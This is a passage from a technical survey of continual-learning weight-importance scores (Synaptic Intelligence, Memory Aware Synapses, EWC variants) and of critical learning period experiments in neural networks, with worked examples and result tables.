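Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses, both from 2017, keep EWC's quadratic penalty but replace Fisher information with other measures of a weight's importance. Synaptic Intelligence records how each weight moved during training, and Memory Aware Synapses measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, without using labels. If all three measures pick out the same weights, the scores probably reflect something real about the network. That agreement would be weaker evidence if the formulas turned out to compute nearly the same thing.

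### Synaptic Intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, start from each weight's contribution to the drop in loss, which is its slope $g_k(t)$ times its movement $\Delta\theta_k(t)$, added up over all the training steps:

$$\omega_k = -\sum_t g_k(t)\,\Delta\theta_k(t)$$

The minus sign makes $\omega_k$ positive if the weight's movement lowered the loss. The importance score divides this contribution by the square of the net distance the weight travelled:

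$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{(\theta_k^{\text{end}} - \theta_k^{\text{start}})^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ keeps the score finite for a weight that finishes where it started. On the next task, the penalty is $c\sum_k \Omega_k(\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{end}})^2$, where $c$ sets its strength.

Dividing by the squared distance turns the score from a measure of contribution into a measure of sensitivity, taken along the training path instead of at its end. Take the earlier two-weight model, whose old loss has curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and suppose that training starts with the first weight 0.1 away from its best value and the second 3 away. By the time both weights reach their best values, the first has contributed 0.05 to the drop in loss and the second 0.45, so the second is nine times as important by contribution. Dividing by the squared distances, 0.01 and 9, gives final scores of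 5 and 0.05, which are half the curvatures. With $c = 1$, the penalty then equals the old loss.

This match is exact when the loss is quadratic and the weights don't interact. If they do interact, the score generally also depends on where training began. Zenke and colleagues show that the contributions $\omega_k$ are still proportional to the Hessian's diagonal when averaged over random starting points. If the loss curves in only one direction, this holds without averaging. In a real network the curvature changes during training, so they expect no simple formula linking the path score to sensitivity at the end.

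EWC needs a separate pass over the data once a task is finished, while the path score builds up during training from gradients the program computes anyway. When a network fits every example perfectly under a squared-error loss, the empirical Fisher falls to zero, but the path score doesn't, because it still reflects how much training reduced the loss. However, the path score is zero for any weight that never moved, even a useful one.

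On ten permuted-digit tasks, Synaptic Intelligence did about as well as EWC. The comparison was loose because Zenke and colleagues took EWC's curve from Kirkpatrick and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the method. They suggested that the two methods performed alike because their importance scores were correlated.

### Memory Aware Synapses

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, ask how much the network's output changes when a weight changes, without reference to the loss. If $f(x_n;\theta)$ is the list of outputs for input $x_n$, the score averages the size of its slope over $N$ inputs:

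$$\Omega_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\|\frac{\partial f(x_n;\theta)}{\partial \theta_k}\right\|$$

This takes one gradient calculation per output. To get by with a single calculation per input, they use the slope of the output's squared length instead:

$$\Omega_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \|f(x_n;\theta)\|^2}{\partial \theta_k}\right|$$

In their tests, the two versions led to the same amount of forgetting, about 0.5 percentage points, but they are different quantities. In the logistic unit with $x = 1$, the output before conversion to a probability is simply $w$. Its slope is 1 for any $w$, so the first formula gives weights of 0, 2.2 and 4.6 the same score. The second gives them scores of 0, 4.4 and 9.2. This ranks them in the same order as the damage from removing them, and in the reverse of their order by Fisher information. The shortcut favours weights that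 feed large outputs, whether positive or negative. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* criticises the method for this, because a large negative output belongs to a class that the network gives a very low probability.

Aljundi and colleagues compared the methods on a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In four experiments with two tasks each, accuracy on the first task fell by an average of 0.8 points with Memory Aware Synapses, 1.2 with EWC and 1.7 with Synaptic Intelligence, compared with 8 to 13 points without protection. Over a sequence of eight tasks, average final accuracy was 52.7% with Memory Aware Synapses and 50.5% with Synaptic Intelligence. Pretraining puts Synaptic Intelligence at a disadvantage because many useful weights barely change afterwards, so the method scores them too low.

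Because the method needs no labels, it can compute scores on any inputs the network receives in use. In one test, Aljundi and colleagues computed them only on images of a single kind of flower. After eight tasks, the network had forgotten 2% on that flower and 8% on the whole flower dataset. It also reached 84% on the last task, compared with 69% when the scores covered all the data. A weight can therefore be important for some inputs and not for others, so any importance score depends on the data used to compute it.

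### How closely the scores agree

Kutalev (2022), in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, trained one small network on ten permuted-digit tasks and computed several importance scores for the same weights, layer by layer. Memory Aware Synapses correlated above 0.8 with both Fisher information and Synaptic Intelligence, which correlated above 0.75 with each other.

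A fourth score, the total signal that passes through each connection, had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the others in the input layer and a negative one in the output layer. Yet Kutalev reports that it prevents forgetting about as well as they do. Kutalev and Lapina (2022), in *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues*, also got similar results with total-signal and Fisher scores when they shrank the training steps of important weights instead of pulling the weights back. These results, and the random scores that beat EWC in the experiments by Lubana and colleagues, suggest that a method can prevent forgetting without ranking the weights very accurately.

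Some of the agreement in the input layer may also come from pixels that stay black throughout a task. All four methods give the weights attached to these pixels a score of zero for that task, which raises the correlations even if the methods disagree about the other weights.

### Synaptic Intelligence mostly measures gradient noise

Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, explains why such different formulas agree. Synaptic Intelligence is supposed to multiply each weight's movement by the true slope of the loss. In practice it uses the slope from the current batch, and that same batch also determined the movement. Let the true slope be $g$ and the batch's slope $g + \sigma$, where the noise $\sigma$ averages zero. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, the recorded contribution averages

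$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[(g+\sigma)^2] = \eta\,(g^2 + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2])$$

The correct value is $\eta g^2$. The noise doesn't cancel, because it enters twice with the same sign. If the true slope is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the program records, on average, 101 times the weight's real contribution. Zenke and colleagues had already noted that noise inflates their scores. Benzing found that the inflation was five to six times as large as the rest of the score.

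The inflation is still informative. A weight's slope is noisy when different examples push the weight in different directions, and near a minimum the empirical Fisher measures this spread. Synaptic Intelligence therefore accumulates an estimate of Fisher information, though it was not designed to. With Adam, which divides each step by the square root of the running average of squared gradients, the sum is close to the square root of that estimate.

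The importance score in Memory Aware Synapses is also close to the square root of Fisher information, but for a different reason. When the network is confident, the score is roughly proportional to the average absolute slope of the log probability, while Fisher information is the average squared slope. If the slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square. The measured correlation between the score and the square root of Fisher information was about 0.9 on permuted digits and close to 1 on a sequence of CIFAR tasks.

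To find out which part of Synaptic Intelligence prevents forgetting, Benzing built two variants. One takes the slope from an independent batch, which removes the inflation. The other keeps only the inflation, so that it multiplies each weight's movement by nothing but noise. Average accuracy over all tasks, in per cent, was:

| Score | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2 | 74.4 |
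| Synaptic Intelligence, inflation removed | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Synaptic Intelligence, inflation only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of Fisher information | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher information (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

The inflation alone works as well as the full method, so the path record that motivated Synaptic Intelligence does not explain why the method works. The corrected version still has some value compared with simpler penalties. On permuted MNIST, a penalty with equal scores reached only 88% accuracy, and scores based on the size of each weight stayed below 95%.

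If this explanation is right, larger batches should hurt Synaptic Intelligence because they have less noise. Accuracy did fall when Benzing raised the batch size from 256 to 2,048, from 97.2% to 96.2% on permuted MNIST and from 74.4% to 70.0% on split CIFAR. A replacement score that estimates the square root of Fisher information directly, with a correction for batch size, lost almost no accuracy on permuted MNIST and none on split CIFAR.

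These results suggest that watching training can be a misleading way to find important weights. A path-based score depends on the batch size, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule as well as on the network. Benzing describes an extreme case in which an optimiser that divides each step by the squared gradient would give every weight the same score. Measuring the weights' real contributions requires a second, independent batch at each step.

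Taking the square root of the scores keeps the weights in the same order but narrows the gaps between them. In the earlier two-weight example, Fisher scores of 10 and 0.1 become about 3.2 and 0.32. When the penalty's strength is set so that task B's loss ends at 1.67 in each case, task A's loss rises by 0.33 with Fisher scores, 0.57 with their square roots and 2.53 with equal scores. The square roots keep most of the Fisher scores' advantage over equal scores, which helps to explain why the methods perform so similarly.

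The three methods largely approximate the same quantity, so they can share its errors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' noise test on Breakout is a better check because they disturbed the weights and measured the damage.

### Why one score per weight can mislead

All of these methods give each weight a separate score, so they ignore interactions just as the diagonal Fisher does. Take again a network whose output depends on two weights only through their sum, $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, and scale the output so that the full Fisher matrix is

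$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal scores are 1 and 1. The cost of a move $d$ is $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$:

| Move | True cost | Cost according to the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, -1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The diagonal charges too much for the first move and too little for the second.

Tuning $\lambda$ can't correct both errors. If training starts from (0, 0) and the new task has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1 - \theta_2 - 2)^2$, the weights (1, -1) reduce that loss to zero without raising the old task's loss. Training with the full-matrix penalty reaches these weights. With the diagonal penalty at $\lambda = 1$, training stops at about (0.67, -0.67), leaving a loss of 0.22 on the new task without helping the old one.

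Now suppose the new task's loss is instead $\tfrac12(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2)^2$, which is smallest when the sum is 2. The best compromise has a sum of 1 and a loss of 0.5 on each task. With the diagonal penalty, the sum rises to 1.33 and the old task's loss reaches 0.89. Doubling $\lambda$ gives the best compromise here, but it raises the needless loss in the first case from 0.22 to 0.5.

### Interactions within a layer

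A full Fisher matrix is too large to store, but Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, keep the interactions between weights in the same layer. A layer multiplies its inputs $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the sums $h = Wa$. For a single example, the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's weights is exactly

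$$aa^\top \otimes \mathcal{H}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the curvature with respect to $h$. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Two weights that feed the same unit therefore interact in proportion to the product of their inputs. If a unit has two inputs that both equal 1, $aa^\top$ is the matrix of ones in the example above.

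To cover a whole dataset, the method averages the two factors separately, as if they were independent. Call the averages $Q$ and $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$. For a change $\Delta W$ in the layer's weights, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Delta W^\top\, \bar{\mathcal{H}}\, \Delta W\, Q\right)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two factors together have two million entries, only twice the number of diagonal scores. In practice, Ritter and colleagues use Fisher information instead of the Hessian to rule out negative curvature, as EWC does.

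The method still treats layers as independent, so it misses cases where a change in one layer offsets a change in another, such as multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10.

On a sequence of 50 permuted-digit tasks, a network with only 100 units in each of its two hidden layers kept an average accuracy above 90%, almost as high as when it was trained on all the data together. The diagonal version, which ignores interactions between weights, did clearly worse. Ritter and colleagues also recomputed the old tasks' curvature at the latest weights, which requires the old data, but this made no significant difference. So on these tasks, ignoring interactions hurt the diagonal method much more than using out-of-date scores did.

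They then trained a network on five image datasets in turn. Final accuracy in per cent was:

| Dataset, in order of training | Synaptic Intelligence | Diagonal EWC | Kronecker-factored EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 87.3 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| notMNIST (letters) | 79.1 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 77.4 | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 57.6 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
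| Average | 77.2 | 83.0 | 85.3 |

Keeping the interactions between weights hardly changed accuracy on the first three datasets but raised it by about six percentage points on each of the last two. Diagonal EWC preserved performance on the early tasks well enough. Its main problem here was that it hindered later learning, as we would expect if it penalized many harmless changes like (1, -1).

Synaptic Intelligence did much worse than diagonal EWC on the early datasets, even though its scores are supposed to track the square root of Fisher information. One reason may be that the sequence begins with easy datasets. According to Benzing, gradients shrink quickly on an easy task, so the path sum stays small and the method protects that task too little.

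*Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) extends the approach to pretrained models by applying Laplace approximations to methods that fine-tune only a small number of parameters.

### A single direction in diffusion models

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, study networks in which one direction accounts for most of the Fisher matrix. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and it learns to do this by predicting the noise in corrupted training images. When an image is almost entirely noise, the model's task is nearly the same whatever the picture was. The gradients of different examples then point in almost the same direction, that of their average $\mu$, and the empirical Fisher matrix is close to $c\,\mu\mu^\top$ for some number $c$. Such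 a matrix has rank 1, which means that it charges for movement in only one direction:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\left(\mu^\top(\theta - \theta^*)\right)^2$$

Apart from $c$, this requires storing one number per weight, as the diagonal does. With $\mu = (1, 1)$ and $c = 1$, it equals the matrix in the two-weight example.

To check the approximation, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model small enough to compute its full Fisher matrix. At the noisiest steps, the leading direction explained roughly 99% of the total. The diagonal had a relative error close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as a matrix of zeros would have. This error overstates the problem because the off-diagonal entries vastly outnumber the diagonal ones. The effect on learning depends on which way the weights move.

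They then trained larger models on sequences of image classes. Most runs also used replay, in which the new model trains on images generated by its predecessor and learns to match the predecessor's predictions. The table gives the average Fréchet inception distance after the last task. This distance measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
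|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 10.1 | 19.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal EWC | 14.3 | 27.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and rank-1 EWC | 7.6 | 15.4 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Diagonal EWC only | 62.2 | 99.9 | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-1 EWC only | 65.2 | 96.9 | 120.0 | 74.3 |

With replay, the rank-1 penalty improved the images on all four datasets, while the diagonal penalty made them worse than using no penalty. Without replay, neither penalty worked well. The rank-1 penalty produced better images on ImageNet but led to slightly more forgetting than the diagonal penalty on every dataset. Wang and colleagues think that without replay, the solutions to different tasks lie too far apart for any penalty of this kind to work, and that replay brings them closer together.

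The comparison used the same $\lambda$ of 15,000 for both penalties, although the best value can differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of score. A better-tuned diagonal penalty might therefore have done less harm. The rank-1 method takes its direction from the average gradient, which is zero at an exact minimum, so it relies on training stopping a little short of one.

Nor is the structure universal. In a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator, the leading direction explained only about half of the total.

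### Directions and individual weights

The two-weight example can also be written with the parameters $s = \theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $t = \theta_1 - \theta_2$. The network can still compute exactly the same functions, but now one parameter has a Fisher score of 1 and the other a score of 0. Whether the network has two moderately important parameters or one important and one irrelevant parameter therefore depends on the choice of parameters, even though the direction that changes the output is the same in both cases. One method that Benzing lists uses this by rotating the network's parameters until the latest Fisher matrix is diagonal, so that scoring each parameter separately loses less information.

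Importance may therefore belong to directions in the space of weights more than to the weights themselves. If 100 weights affect the output only through their sum, each has the same Fisher score, so a list of scores shows 100 equally important weights. But the output is sensitive to only one direction out of 100, and the weights can move along the other 99 without changing it. A per-weight score still measures the effect of changing one weight slightly while the others stay fixed, but training on a new task changes all of them at once.

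## What do critical learning period experiments show?

Critical-period experiments temporarily corrupt a network's training data, which is called a deficit, and compare its final accuracy with that of a network trained only on clean data. EWC and related methods instead score the weights of a trained network.

### Blur at the start of training

Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called filters across an image, on the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. For the first $t_0$ epochs, they blurred every image by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again, which destroys fine detail but keeps rough shapes and colours. They then trained the network on the original images for another 160 epochs (300 in the 2017 version of the paper). Every network had the same amount of training on clear images, so those that saw blurred images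 for longer had more training in total.

Without blur, the network misclassified about 6.4% of the test images. Blur did little harm if it ended early, but the damage remained if the blur lasted beyond about 40 to 60 epochs. After 140 blurred epochs, the final error was over 18%, nearly three times the error without blur. This is an increase of about 180%, not the 300% that Achille and colleagues report.

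A longer deficit also ends later, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of duration from that of timing. Achille and colleagues therefore also blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. It did the most harm when it began near epoch 30, and almost none when it began late in training. The sensitive period comes when a normally trained network's test error is still dropping fast.

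The resulting curves look much like those for kittens that had one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages. However, the network's deficit was blurred images, not the loss of input from one eye. Achille and colleagues used the kitten data because there were too few measurements of animals with cataracts to draw a comparable curve. The similarity in shape is only weak evidence of a common cause.

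Other researchers have found the same basic result. Pawlak (2025) repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than in the original, but it fell in the same way as the deficit got longer. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) found a similar effect in face recognition in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*. They trained one network for 500 epochs on a mixture of blurred and sharp faces, and gave another the same training after 250 epochs on blurred faces alone. Despite its extra training, the second network did worse at every level of blur in the test images.

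### What the controls rule out

Some deficits do no lasting damage. Achille and colleagues trained a network on upside-down images for more than 100 epochs, and it soon recovered once they turned the images upright. It also recovered after they swapped the labels, for example by labeling every cat as a ship. Both changes leave the fine detail of the images intact. Initially training on the wrong task is therefore not enough to cause a critical period.

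To imitate a complete loss of sight, Achille and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, and the network had to memorise the label given to each noise pattern. They avoided blank images because a network that always gets the same input quickly finds a trivial solution and then can't train on new data. Noise produced a longer but milder critical period than blur did, even though blurred photographs keep some information about the originals and noise has none. A lack of useful information early in training therefore can't be the whole explanation. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur does more harm because it teaches the network that images have no fine structure.

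They also changed the network and the training method:

| Change | Critical period for blur | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, whose shortcut connections help gradients reach the early layers | Present, and sharper | The gradients are too weak to retrain the early layers |
| Fully connected network on MNIST digits | Present | The effect requires convolution or natural images |
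| Adam instead of plain gradient descent | Present | The effect comes from one training algorithm |
| Constant learning rate | Present, over a longer time | The effect comes only from the shrinking steps |

The MNIST network showed a critical period without weight decay, so weight decay isn't necessary for the effect, though stronger weight decay made the critical period longer in the main network. Weak gradients don't seem to explain the effect either, since towards the end of training the gradients in the first layers were, if anything, larger in networks trained with blur.

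The learning-rate control is limited because it tested only a low rate. In the main experiment, the rate starts at 0.05 and falls by 3% per epoch, so after 140 epochs of blurred images, training on clean images begins at about one seventieth of the initial rate. Achille and colleagues removed this difference by keeping the rate constant, but they set it to 0.001, which the usual schedule reaches only after nearly 130 epochs. The control shows that the rate doesn't have to fall for the damage to last, but not that the damage would last at a high rate. Pawlak found that raising the rate again after the deficit repairs most of it.

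Some of the network's resistance to late 40-epoch deficits may also come from the learning rate schedule rather than from anything the network has learned. By epoch 100 the learning rate is about 5% of its initial value, so blur that begins then can't move the weights far.

The same deficit impaired deeper networks more. But in that experiment, each added block of layers also doubled the number of filters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of depth and size.

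### Which deficits leave lasting damage

Pawlak tried 17 standard image corruptions at severity 5, the highest level on the usual scale, and sorted them by the accuracy lost after clean training:

| Lasting loss | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Brightness, colour saturation, spatter |
| Under 2 points | Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur; fog, frost and snow; impulse noise |
| Over 2 points | Pixelation, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, glass blur, Gaussian noise, speckle noise |

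Changes in brightness and colour did no harm, which fits the idea that the damage depends on spatial detail. But which deficit does the most harm also depends on severity. At severity 5, 140 epochs of added Gaussian noise did more lasting harm than the same period of Gaussian blur or pixelation. When Pawlak extended the scale to severity 9, noise did the least harm of the three. (Pawlak added noise to the photographs, while Achille and colleagues replaced the photographs with noise.) Pawlak attributes the reversal to severe blur and pixelation removing medium-sized detail as well as fine detail. The loss of fine detail alone therefore doesn't predict how much damage a deficit will do.

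A deficit can also affect only some classes. When Pawlak corrupted images of a single class, the network later gave that label to many images of other classes. When half the classes had the deficit, the network often confused them with the clean classes, in both directions, but did not start confusing the clean classes with each other. The network may have learned to use the corruption as a clue to the label, since only certain classes had it. Overall accuracy can stay high despite these errors, which makes them easy to miss.

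Too little data can have a similar effect to bad data. Pawlak trained a network on only 1,000 images, 2% of the training set, before giving it the rest. Although those images were clean, this left a larger gap than the image corruptions did.

*Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (Yan, Wang and Li, 2021) reports the same pattern when many devices train one network together. In federated learning, a central server sends the network to some of the devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the results and starts another round. Yan and colleagues simulated 64 devices, with 12 taking part in each round, and let each device use only part of its data at first. If the devices did not switch to their full data by about round 20, final accuracy was lower, no matter how long training continued. The effect appeared with constant learning rates and different batch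 sizes. Changing the weight decay did not alter the shape of the effect, whereas it did in the experiments of Achille and colleagues.

In the reverse experiment, devices used all their data during the early rounds and only 25% afterwards. The network ended with about the same accuracy as with full data throughout. Early data therefore mattered more than later data in these runs.

### Can early blur help?

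A newborn's vision is blurry, and some researchers think this is useful. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues call the critical-period account incomplete because it considers only accuracy on clean images. They blur the training images strongly at first and reduce the blur in stages over the first 20% of training. They then blur one image in five until training ends, to prevent the network from forgetting what it learned from blurred images.

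They tested ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption. The errors, in per cent, were:

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 5.4 | 24.6 |
| Blur reduced in stages, then one image in five | 6.6 | 17.6 |
| One image in five blurred throughout | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| All images blurred for 20 epochs, then none | 20.2 | 23.5 |

The staged method made the network much more robust but slightly reduced its clean accuracy. Mixing in blurred images throughout training brought nearly all of the same benefit with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from including blurred images rather than from showing them first. Katzhendler and Weinshall similarly found that a network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp faces from the start did better than one that saw blurred faces first and sharp ones afterwards.

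The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, which suggests that 20 epochs of training on blurred images should do little harm. Raj and colleagues attribute the high error to catastrophic forgetting of what the network learned from blurred images. Forgetting could explain errors on blurred images, but the network trained on clean images for its last 180 epochs, so it should not make many more errors on those.

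Early blur improved ordinary accuracy in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (2023). A network whose training images gradually became sharper learned everyday object categories better than one that saw only sharp images, and it was also better at later learning finer distinctions within those categories. Blur emphasises an object's overall shape, which may be the most useful cue for such categories. Whether a deficit is harmful may therefore depend on the task and on how suddenly the deficit ends.

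### The filters in the first layer

The first-layer filters show more directly what blur changes inside the network. In the main network of Achille and colleagues, each of these filters covers 3 by 3 pixels. A filter responds to fine detail if its neighbouring weights differ sharply, and to broader patterns if they change gradually.

Achille and colleagues compared the filters of three networks. The first, trained only on sharp images, had many filters for fine detail, while the second, trained only on blurred images, had only smooth filters. The third trained on blurred images until after the critical period and then on sharp ones. Its filters stayed smooth, even though it trained on sharp images for longer than the first network had needed to learn fine-detail filters.

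Other studies support this finding. Katzhendler and Weinshall report that networks trained first on blurred faces developed filters that cover a wider area. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) describes earlier work in which blurry-to-sharp training also left the first layer tuned to coarser patterns. To test how useful the features were, Katzhendler and Weinshall trained a simple classifier on them. Features from the network that began with blur worked less well for recognising indoor scenes, flowers and new faces.

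The filters are the best evidence of where in the network a deficit has a lasting effect. But they don't show that their smoothness causes the loss of accuracy. Later layers had also adapted to blurred images, and they might have used fine detail poorly even if the first layer had provided it. One could test this by giving a damaged network the first-layer filters of a healthy one and retraining only the later layers.

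### Learning to combine two sources

If one of a kitten's eyes is kept closed early in life, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) looked for a similar effect in networks with two inputs. They cut each CIFAR-10 image into left and right halves, passed the halves through separate copies of the early layers of a ResNet-18, and fed the sum of the results into the remaining layers. For the first part of training, they blurred only the right half, again by shrinking the image to 8 by 8 pixels. They then trained for another 180 epochs with both halves clear.

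To see which half each unit relied on, they held one half fixed, varied the other, and recorded how much the unit's output varied. If $V_i(A)$ is the variance of unit $i$ when only source $A$ changes, its relative source variance is

$$\mathrm{RSV}_i = \frac{V_i(A) - V_i(B)}{V_i(A) + V_i(B)}$$

A unit that responds only to $A$ scores 1, one that responds only to $B$ scores -1, and one that responds equally to both scores 0. The score rises quickly as a unit starts to favour one source. For example, if a unit's output is $0.75a + 0.25b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance, then $a$ contributes 9 times as much variance to the output as $b$, and the score is already 0.8.

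After normal training, the units in the last layer before the classifier responded about equally to both halves of the image. After a long enough deficit, they responded almost entirely to the half that had always been sharp, even after the other half had been sharp for 180 epochs. Final accuracy also fell as the deficit got longer, but much less, because one half of an image is often enough to classify it. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed most of the change. The units shifted in the same way when Kleinman and colleagues used a constant learning rate or changed the width of the image strips.

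In another experiment, both halves were sharp but came from different images, and the network had to classify one or the other, chosen at random. This imitates a squint, in which both eyes see well but don't point at the same thing. After a long deficit of this kind, almost every unit responded to only one of the halves. Accuracy fell less than with blur. The network had learned to use each half separately but not to combine them.

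The loss in accuracy is much larger when a task requires both sources. Kleinman and colleagues gave a transformer two frames from a video and trained it to identify which of 400 actions the video showed. Two frames together contain information about movement that neither contains alone. Pairing frames from unrelated videos for 20 of the 120 epochs reduced final accuracy by up to 20% when it was done early in training.

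They suspected that the damage arises because the sources compete. Once the network can solve much of the task with one source, training does less to make it use the other. They also found such interference in linear networks with two layers of weights, but not in those with one. To reduce the competition, they hid 75% of the patches in both frames and trained the video network to fill them in, so that each frame could help reconstruct the other. They then fine-tuned it to recognise actions. A 200-epoch deficit during the 800 epochs of reconstruction training left almost no lasting damage, no matter when it occurred.

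This suggests that critical periods depend on what a network is trained to do as well as on its data. However, the two video experiments also differed in learning rate, length of training and data augmentation, and the reconstruction network had 20 epochs of undisturbed fine-tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the training goal.

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that training separate networks on text and images before joining them may prevent the combined system from learning how text relates to images. Their experiments used only halves of images and pairs of video frames, so this remains a conjecture for text and images.

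### Detecting the period during training

Finding a critical period in these ways takes many training runs, one for each length or starting point of the deficit. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find the period's end in a single run, mainly to save computation. They define the period differently, as the part of training during which computationally intensive additions to the training procedure still improve the final result. Their main addition is showing the network three randomly altered copies of each image per epoch instead of one.

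To find when the critical period ended in one case, researchers trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, testing 200 schedules that differed in when training switched from three copies to one. They judged that the period ended at epoch 24. Switching later than epoch 60 improved accuracy slightly, but not enough to justify using three copies for longer.

They then looked for a signal that would reveal this moment during training, and settled on how far the weights have turned from their random starting values. If $\theta^0$ is the list of all the initial weights and $\theta^i$ the list after epoch $i$, the cosine distance between them is

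$$1 - \frac{\theta^0 \cdot \theta^i}{\|\theta^0\|\,\|\theta^i\|}$$

The distance is 0 at the start and reaches 1 when the two weight vectors are at right angles. It grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The method divides the epoch number and the distance by their maximum values, then fits a straight line to the latest five epochs. By this method, the critical period ends when the line's angle falls below 45 degrees. In the test case, this happened at epoch 24, which matches the result from the full set of runs.

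On this scale, 45 degrees is a slope of 1. If the maximum is the distance at the end of the run, the rule ends the period when the weights start turning more slowly than their average over the whole run. A program can't calculate that average until the run ends, so it would have to estimate the final distance. Fukase and colleagues also chose the 45-degree threshold from their own early experiments, so a match in one case is only modest support for it.

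They applied the rule to a 50-layer ResNet on five datasets. The last column below is calculated from the time saved, assuming training time is proportional to the number of images processed.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Training time saved | Approximate end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | -0.32 | 49% | Epoch 52 |
| CIFAR-100 | -2.36 | 49% | Epoch 52 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | +1.02 | 66% | Epoch 3 |
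| Tiny ImageNet | -0.20 | 60% | Epoch 19 |
| ImageNet30 | +0.34 | 62% | Epoch 15 |

The savings are large, and accuracy fell noticeably only on CIFAR-100. But on EuroSAT the rule seems to have ended the period almost immediately, and accuracy still went up, so the extra copies may never have helped there. Switching at an arbitrary early epoch might have worked just as well, so the good results don't prove that the rule's timing was right.

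A comparison using smaller datasets gives better evidence that early data matter more. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, leaving out a random half of the images in every epoch lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while doing so only after the detected critical period lowered it by 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 2.9 and 1.4 points.

*DeFL* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to identify critical periods in federated learning, using a measure based on the size of the gradients. The measure also helps to detect devices that send malicious updates. *DeFL* predates the paper by Fukase and colleagues, who write that no earlier work had offered a systematic way to identify critical periods.

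Neither method tests whether a temporary deficit would do lasting harm. Extra copies of an image may stop helping at about the time blur stops doing damage, but the two could also happen at different times. The cosine distance also combines all the weights into one number, so it can show when the network as a whole is changing quickly but not which weights account for the change.

### From sensitive times to individual weights

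A deficit changes the data that every weight learns from, so these experiments show when training is sensitive to a deficit and which kinds of features are affected, but not which individual weights matter. The filters narrow the search to one layer, and relative source variance shows what each unit responds to, but neither measures how much accuracy depends on a particular weight.

A weight can be important even if it has no critical period. When Achille and colleagues swapped the labels, the network easily relearned how its final layer assigns features to classes. The network could not classify anything without that layer's weights, yet they can be learned at almost any stage of training.

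Even if the critical period were the same in every training run, the weights that matter could differ between networks. Weights start at random values, so any filter in the first layer could come to detect a given edge. Two networks may both need filters for fine detail by epoch 60, but those filters may consist of entirely different weights.

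## Does Fisher information during training explain critical periods?

Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information throughout training to try to link the timing of critical periods to the weights. It peaked around the time when blurred training images did the most lasting harm, and they concluded that the connections a network uses become fixed early in training. Two later studies found that Fisher information early in training predicts final accuracy, but they disagree about whether high values predict higher or lower accuracy.

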